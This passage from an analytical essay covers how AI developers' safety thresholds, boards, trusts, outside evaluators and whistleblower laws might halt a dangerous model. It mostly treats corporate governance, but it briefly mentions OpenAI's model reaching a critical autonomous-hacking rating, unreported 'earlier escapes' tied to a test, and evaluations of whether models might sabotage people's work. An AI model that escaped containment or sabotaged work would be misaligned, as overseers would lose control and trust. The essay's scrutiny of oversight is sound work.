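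Under another July change, AI that only makes up for a slowdown does not cross the threshold. If progress would have fallen to half its usual pace and AI restores it, AI has doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but this does not count. Anthropic wants to detect progress that feeds on itself, and steady progress may not, so the reasoning is sound for that purpose. The public's concern is broader, because fast progress can outrun safety work whatever causes it. A company could also come to rely on AI for half of its progress without crossing the threshold.

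Not every amendment loosened the rules for Anthropic. In April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, the power to request outside reviews. The July text also let the company count a doubling it expected but had not yet observed, which allows an earlier warning.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicted that if a model crossed a company's threshold but seemed harmless in doing so, the company would change the threshold or otherwise ignore it. He also expected companies to act if a model was obviously dangerous but had technically not crossed the threshold. He wants them to honour thresholds even when they think a case "should not count". An easier safeguard would be to report each result under both the old and new wording for a year after any change, so that outsiders could see whether the change had affected the conclusion.

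### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates how dangerous a model's abilities are, with "Critical" as the top rating. In the April 2025 edition, OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified which safeguards would be good enough for that level.

OpenAI applied the rule on 7 August 2026, when it slowed its work on Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in the model. This is the clearest case so far of a threshold making an AI company hold back, and OpenAI did so without waiting for proof that the model had reached it.

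On 3 September, 27 days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. By then OpenAI no longer doubted the danger. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra meets the Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI had strengthened the protection around the model. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, closer monitoring and encryption of checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, most users could use Astra to review code for weaknesses but not to write attacks. OpenAI planned to give the advanced abilities first to a group of testers and later to defenders through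 a programme called Daybreak Blue.

The rating led to a slowdown of a few weeks, stronger security and a restricted release. That is how the framework should work if the safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI judged both the model and the safeguards, and it badly needed revenue. Outsiders can't tell from the dates alone whether the twenty-seven days reflect excellent engineering or a lenient standard.

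### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic illustrates its research threshold with a normal year in which computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

By the summer, Anthropic was close to that line. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that the company's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. At 1.97, the improvement in the illustration would be about 76 times instead of 81. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed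 the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

Anthropic's position then changed quickly in the documents for its share offering. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. On 9 November it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, "though this assessment is uncertain".

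A company that bases the decision on expectations can respond to an acceleration earlier than one that waits for benchmarks, which measure models that researchers have already built. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

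Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The policy lists measures to take at that point, including ambitious research on security, complete records of AI development that other AI systems search for signs of trouble, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and outside review of its risk reports. The company had started some of these long before, which is better than starting late but left fewer new measures for the threshold to trigger. It had launched the security projects by April. It had also set a goal of becoming better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal on 6 October.

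It is unclear whether Anthropic's promises to delay apply now. They cover a "highly capable" model that Anthropic has built or "will imminently" build. A model it expects to build might count, but the promises apply only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, or that all competitors have strong safeguards. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise that depends on a clear lead probably doesn't apply.

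Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models twenty days after the announcement, Eadicicco reported. The threshold may have influenced that decision, but the policy didn't require a pause. The company had told investors on 2 November that it was considering an amendment to keep the development of frontier models under human control, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). A month later, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a separate policy framework on the pace of development. The framework is due about two months after the company met the threshold.

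### Features that make stopping easier

Research on escalation suggests several features that would make it harder to justify ignoring a threshold. The table compares the two companies' policies. The entries on OpenAI's decision-maker and default come from the April 2025 edition of its framework.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable trigger | Partly: a doubled pace, but someone must judge the cause | Partly: a described ability, which tests and experts assess |
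| Named decision-maker | Yes: the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes: the chief executive or someone he designates |
| Default of stopping | Only in some competitive situations | Yes, for a Critical model without specified safeguards |
| Public record of amendments | Yes, with marked-up copies of recent versions | A dated list of changes to Astra's safety documentation |
| Conditions for resuming | A strong argument that the risk is contained, or the loss of its lead | Safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient |

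Naming a decision-maker prevents everyone from assuming that somebody else will act. But in both companies that person is the chief executive, who has the most to defend, or someone who works for him. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

Whether a company stops or continues by default matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose its staff honestly assess 100 models and find 30 clearly safe, 10 clearly dangerous and 60 impossible to classify. The company will halt 70 of them if it stops unless a model is shown to be safe, but only 10 if it continues unless a model is shown to be dangerous. Anthropic says its models have already entered such a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, so the choice of default may decide more cases than the exact threshold.

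Without conditions for resuming, a pause lasts until the company loses patience. Maya's company could write that it will ship again once a repaired robot passes 10,000 presses at an independent laboratory. Anthropic's condition about losing its lead is weaker, because a rival's progress would end the delay even if the model was still as dangerous.

### The cost of a bad stop

The main objection to strict thresholds is that they will sometimes halt a safe model. A company that stops for months because of a faulty test loses money, and patients or engineers who would have used the model lose its benefits. An override can deal with this if the people who want to continue can't grant it to themselves. Anthropic has part of such a rule, which requires both the board and the trust to approve the risk report if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models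 already pose. A stronger version would also require the company to publish its reasons at once and make the permission expire after, say, 90 days.

A stop might also let a less careful rival take the lead. OpenAI took this possibility seriously too, and in 2025 it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A promise that depends on what rivals do is better than none, and it gives them a reason to show that they are careful. But it is fragile when it depends on all of them. If Anthropic has five relevant competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence of its safeguards, the chance that all five will do so is only about a third (0.8⁵).

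The objection is much weaker against short stops. A company with a three-month lead can pause for two weeks and still be ahead, whatever its rivals do. It could therefore promise a brief stop unconditionally, use the time to check whether the alarm was real, and make only a longer stop depend on what competitors do.

Amodei considers a full halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement. A threshold in law would bind American rivals at the same time, and a company could not amend it after seeing its own test results.

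## Who can reverse a decision that founders will not?

Until a government passes such a law, only people who already have some influence over the company might stop a founder. These include directors, trustees, evaluators, employees and investors. The best candidates are people who had no part in the original choice, as when new bank managers wrote off loans that their predecessors had kept. But they also need information, authority and time. If Tom had no part in Maya's investment and thinks it should end, he still has to see the engineer's report on the stop button, have the authority to refuse the next payment, and be at the firm a month later to keep the refusal in place. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had the authority, but most of them lost their seats within days.

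### OpenAI's nonprofit board

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Delaware's attorney general made these powers one of the conditions for not opposing the change (Delaware News, 2025). Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), this control lasts as long as the Foundation holds a special class of shares.

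The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a model's release. When the company's directors decide a safety question, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. Critics conceded in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the restructuring was a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal, though they still thought it contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

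The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested model delays twice and had caused others by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. This is encouraging, but unopposed delays are only a mild test of the committee's independence.

Kolter is the only Foundation director who doesn't also sit on the company's board. If the others approve a launch as company directors, they would have to reverse their own decision as Foundation directors to stop it. OpenAI agreed that within a year of the restructuring it would name a second director who would serve only the Foundation, but it had not done so by September 2026. By then it had added two people to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. According to the Harvard law professor Jesse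 Fried, Altman selected the current board himself (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Formally, the outgoing directors appointed its first members in 2023.

The committee may also lack the information it needs to overrule a judgement. On 27 June 2026, weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, its staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about this or about earlier escapes. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company.

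Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. A founder could not abolish the committee but might still influence who sits on it and what its members learn.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware may be better placed than the committee. They didn't choose Altman, they can go to court, and they don't depend on OpenAI for their jobs. Fortune reported that more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, had urged them in a letter to intervene in the restructuring. The two offices obtained 20 concessions, though we can't tell how much the letter contributed. OpenAI will have to ask them if it wants to loosen the terms, and Jesse Fried wouldn't be surprised if it did so before selling shares to the public. But they are not close to OpenAI's daily decisions, and they are elected or appointed officials with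 many other cases.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the directors, and the seven co-founders will jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else. Anthropic will issue that share just before it completes its public offering, which was still pending when it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November.

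| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust | Anthropic founders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | Appoints and can remove all of them | Elects and can remove four of seven | Controls the election of the other three |
| Other powers | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Advises, but doesn't manage the company or set strategy | 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters |
| When the power ends | When the Foundation no longer holds its special shares | No expiry date | When fewer than three founders have remained in the group for 90 days |
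| Who can change it | OpenAI, with the attorneys general's agreement | A supermajority of stockholders, under the 2023 design | The board and shareholders, so the founders can block a change |

The trustees are more independent of Anthropic's founders than most OpenAI Foundation directors are of OpenAI's management. According to Anthropic, they own no shares in the company and receive none of its profits. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Four of the five seats are filled, and the current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

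Anthropic's trustees influence the company mainly by choosing directors. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the trust as able to block important decisions. But according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the company's filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over strategy and daily management. Both descriptions can be right if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it appoints. Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

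A board majority can normally dismiss a chief executive, so the trust's four directors could in principle remove Dario Amodei. But they are a majority only when all four seats are full, and one fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty on 7 October (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors on each side, and under the company's rules at the time the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He presumably would have one in a vote on his own dismissal, but not in a vote on whether to release a model. The vacancy therefore left the trust without a reliable majority on the questions that matter most for safety.

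Even if the directors dismissed Amodei, he could stay on the board, because the founders would control the vote on his seat. The founders' control also doesn't depend on owning much of the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares and that Anthropic put another 846.8 million, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund. Together the founders therefore own about 10% of Anthropic. If they give away 80% of that, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% and keep the same 50.1% of the vote. They would then have less money at stake in the company's success, but their reputations would depend on it just as much.

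A majority of the co-founders directs the founders' share, so four of them could outvote Amodei. Without a majority, the share follows the votes of the ordinary shareholders. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reports that founders can leave the group by quitting, dying or selling too many shares, and that the group can remove them for "cause". Amodei's co-founders know the company well and could survive a disagreement with him, but they all made the same original choice as he did.

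### Could the trust survive using its power?

Lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the worry that stockholders could overrule the trust whenever it mattered.

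Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter regard investors' power to remove trustees as a strength. They studied the independent directors whom Unilever accepted when it bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. In 2021 those directors decided to end sales through the brand's Israeli licensee, against Unilever's wishes. Unilever lost billions in market value, gave the licensee permanent rights the next year, and later spun off its ice cream business. The directors had achieved the opposite of what they wanted, and Fried thinks OpenAI's directors did the same in 2023. He also thinks trustees who know investors can remove them will avoid going too far.

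That argument makes sense for investors but is less reassuring for anyone who wants the trust to stop a profitable mistake. If trustees back down whenever a large majority of investors objects, they can reverse a decision only if investors don't much mind. Two failures are also too few to show that such guardians usually backfire, and a guardian who quietly prevents a disaster won't appear in a list of cases.

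Whether the founders' share counts in a vote to change the trust matters more to the trust's independence than the trustees' backgrounds do. Suppose a change takes two-thirds of all votes and the founders' share counts. The other shareholders, with 49.9%, could never change the trust alone. The founders would need another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of the remaining votes. A rule designed to protect investors from the trustees would then mostly protect the founders. If the founders' share doesn't count, investors keep their power to change the trust.

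### What outside evaluators can and can't do

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has no part in Anthropic's decisions, but it has seen evidence that the public has not. In October 2025 Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and full drafts of a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR could therefore see what the company was leaving out.

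METR had less complete access to evidence when Anthropic first reported on the risk of AI automating its research. Much of Anthropic's evidence was not public, and the company had shared only some of it with METR, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The evidence included a survey of how people at Anthropic used its models. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

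For the November 2026 assessment described earlier, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. In a separate review, METR also concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. That is a good reason to keep the evidence from rivals, but it leaves the public relying on METR's summary of evidence that Anthropic provided.

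Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold. METR may have influenced the announcement, but the company had already warned investors that it was close to the threshold.

METR has criticised Anthropic's reports more than once, and Anthropic has so far continued to give it access. A conclusion from METR that a product launch should stop would be a harder test. Anthropic could ignore the advice and not invite METR back.

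METR has no authority to act on its evidence, and the trust, which does have authority, depends largely on others for evidence. Anthropic could require evaluators to give their full, unredacted findings to the trustees and management at the same time. The trustees hold no shares and don't work for a rival, so the argument about helping competitors would not apply to them. Nobody has tested whether this would make the trustees act.

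### The cost of speaking up

Employees often see a problem first, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff showed that together they could make a board reverse its decision. An employee who objects alone has much less power and more to lose.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and that the agreement forbade signers to mention it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign. He said the shares at risk made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

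Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that the clause should never have been in its documents. He said he had not known about it and was embarrassed. Vox then published company papers with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel shares, though the signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. Within days OpenAI dropped the threat and released former employees from the promise, unless the promise was mutual. In July 2024 an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained similar promises, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

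OpenAI never carried out the threat, but it would not have needed to if the threat kept everyone quiet. By 2026 Coxon and Robinson could openly criticise their former employers, which suggests that the consequences of leaving had become less severe, though people who stayed silent would be harder to notice.

Two laws now offer whistleblowers some protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else may not qualify. It also doesn't protect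 employees for posting their concerns on X.

In August 2026, the European Union extended its whistleblower rules to breaches of its AI Act. These rules cover a wider group, including contractors and former staff, and they protect public disclosure in some cases, such as when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But the report must concern a breach of the law, so the rules don't protect reports of grave risks that are legal. Both laws help evidence reach someone who might stop a launch, but neither lets the employee stop it.

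### Should worried employees leave?

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He has no frontier company to defend, though the non-profit safety laboratory he runs might hire some of the people who leave.

People whose work makes models more capable have the strongest case for leaving, because their skill speeds up development whatever they privately think of it. A public resignation can also draw attention that an internal memo can't. Amodei called for a slowdown within days of Coxon's resignation, though he gave other reasons. After many resignations, each new one will attract much less attention than the first did.

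The case for a worried employee to stay is that the company will replace her with someone less worried. If she leaves, she also loses access to the evidence, and the colleagues who share her concern lose an ally. But staying helps only if people use their influence. Suppose ten people on a team oppose a dangerous launch, and managers would reconsider if at least six objected. The launch goes ahead if five leave in protest beforehand, but it also goes ahead if all ten stay and none is willing to risk their job by objecting.

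"I can do more good from the inside" is hard to distinguish from escalation of commitment, because someone who has given five years to a company may find a new reason to stay after each disappointment. She could write down which decision she expects to change, and by what date, and show it to a friend outside the company. Colleagues could also agree in confidence to object together once enough of them have signed, so that nobody has to go first. Both ideas are inferences from research on targets and group pressure, and nobody has tested them at an AI company.

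### Arrangements for investors and endorsers

Most of Anthropic's future shareholders will have almost no say. Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting shares. Investors can still sell their shares, refuse to provide more money, or attach conditions to new funding.

| Arrangement | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer who did not make the investment | Banks, investment funds and an experiment with executives | Tested, but not on AI companies |
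| Funding in stages | Venture capital, with mixed results | In use, but safety conditions are a proposal |
| Conditional endorsement | Experiments on minimum targets | Proposal |
| Confidential votes | Weak evidence that audiences discourage changes of mind | Proposal |
| Public credit for revision | Studies of analysts and entrepreneurs | Proposal |

Investors in AI already use staged funding. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, and part of Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. These conditions protect the investors if the business disappoints. Revenue can keep growing while the danger to everyone else increases, so investors would need a separate condition for safety, such as a clean report from an evaluator the company didn't choose.

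Suppose Maya's firm plans to invest $30 million in the robot company. The robot has a 60% chance of passing an independent test of its stop button, which would make it worth $60 million to the firm, and it is worth nothing if it fails. Paying everything now yields $6 million on average (0.6 × 60 − 30). Paying $10 million now and the rest only after a pass raises the average to $14 million, because the firm has a 40% chance of saving $20 million. But if the partners would talk themselves into paying after half of all failures, they lose half of that $8 million improvement. Guler found that venture capital firms became less likely to stop investing over successive rounds, so dividing the money into stages helps only if someone is willing to refuse the later payments.

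The firm could give that decision to Tom, as long as he had no part in the first investment and didn't already love the robot. He should see the evaluator's report before hearing Maya's opinion, and his bonus shouldn't depend on whether her investment looks good. This is the best-supported arrangement in the table.

Maya could also make her praise conditional. Instead of calling the founder the most careful engineer in the industry, she could say that she supports him as long as the robots keep passing an independent safety test, and that she will say so publicly if they stop. The pension fund would then know what her support depends on. If she later changed her mind, she would look less hypocritical, because she would be doing what she had promised. The danger is that she chooses a test so easy that the robots can never fail it, and sounds careful without risking anything.

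Confidential votes might help most where partners trade favours. If nobody can see how a partner voted on a colleague's failing company, she can't prove that she kept her side of a bargain, so the bargain is worth less. But the experiments on audiences found small or uncertain effects, and secrecy lets people vote carelessly or selfishly without explaining themselves. Partners could vote in private and still publish the reasons for the firm's decision.

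Giving people credit for changing their minds is the least certain idea. Brokerage clients slightly favoured analysts who revised their forecasts, but observers in other experiments trusted people who stuck to their decisions. Praising every reversal would encourage people to give up too easily. An investment firm could instead publish a yearly account of the decisions it reversed, the evidence that prompted each reversal, and how the abandoned companies did afterwards. Maya might find it easier to withdraw her support if her firm had already shown that people who did so kept their jobs.
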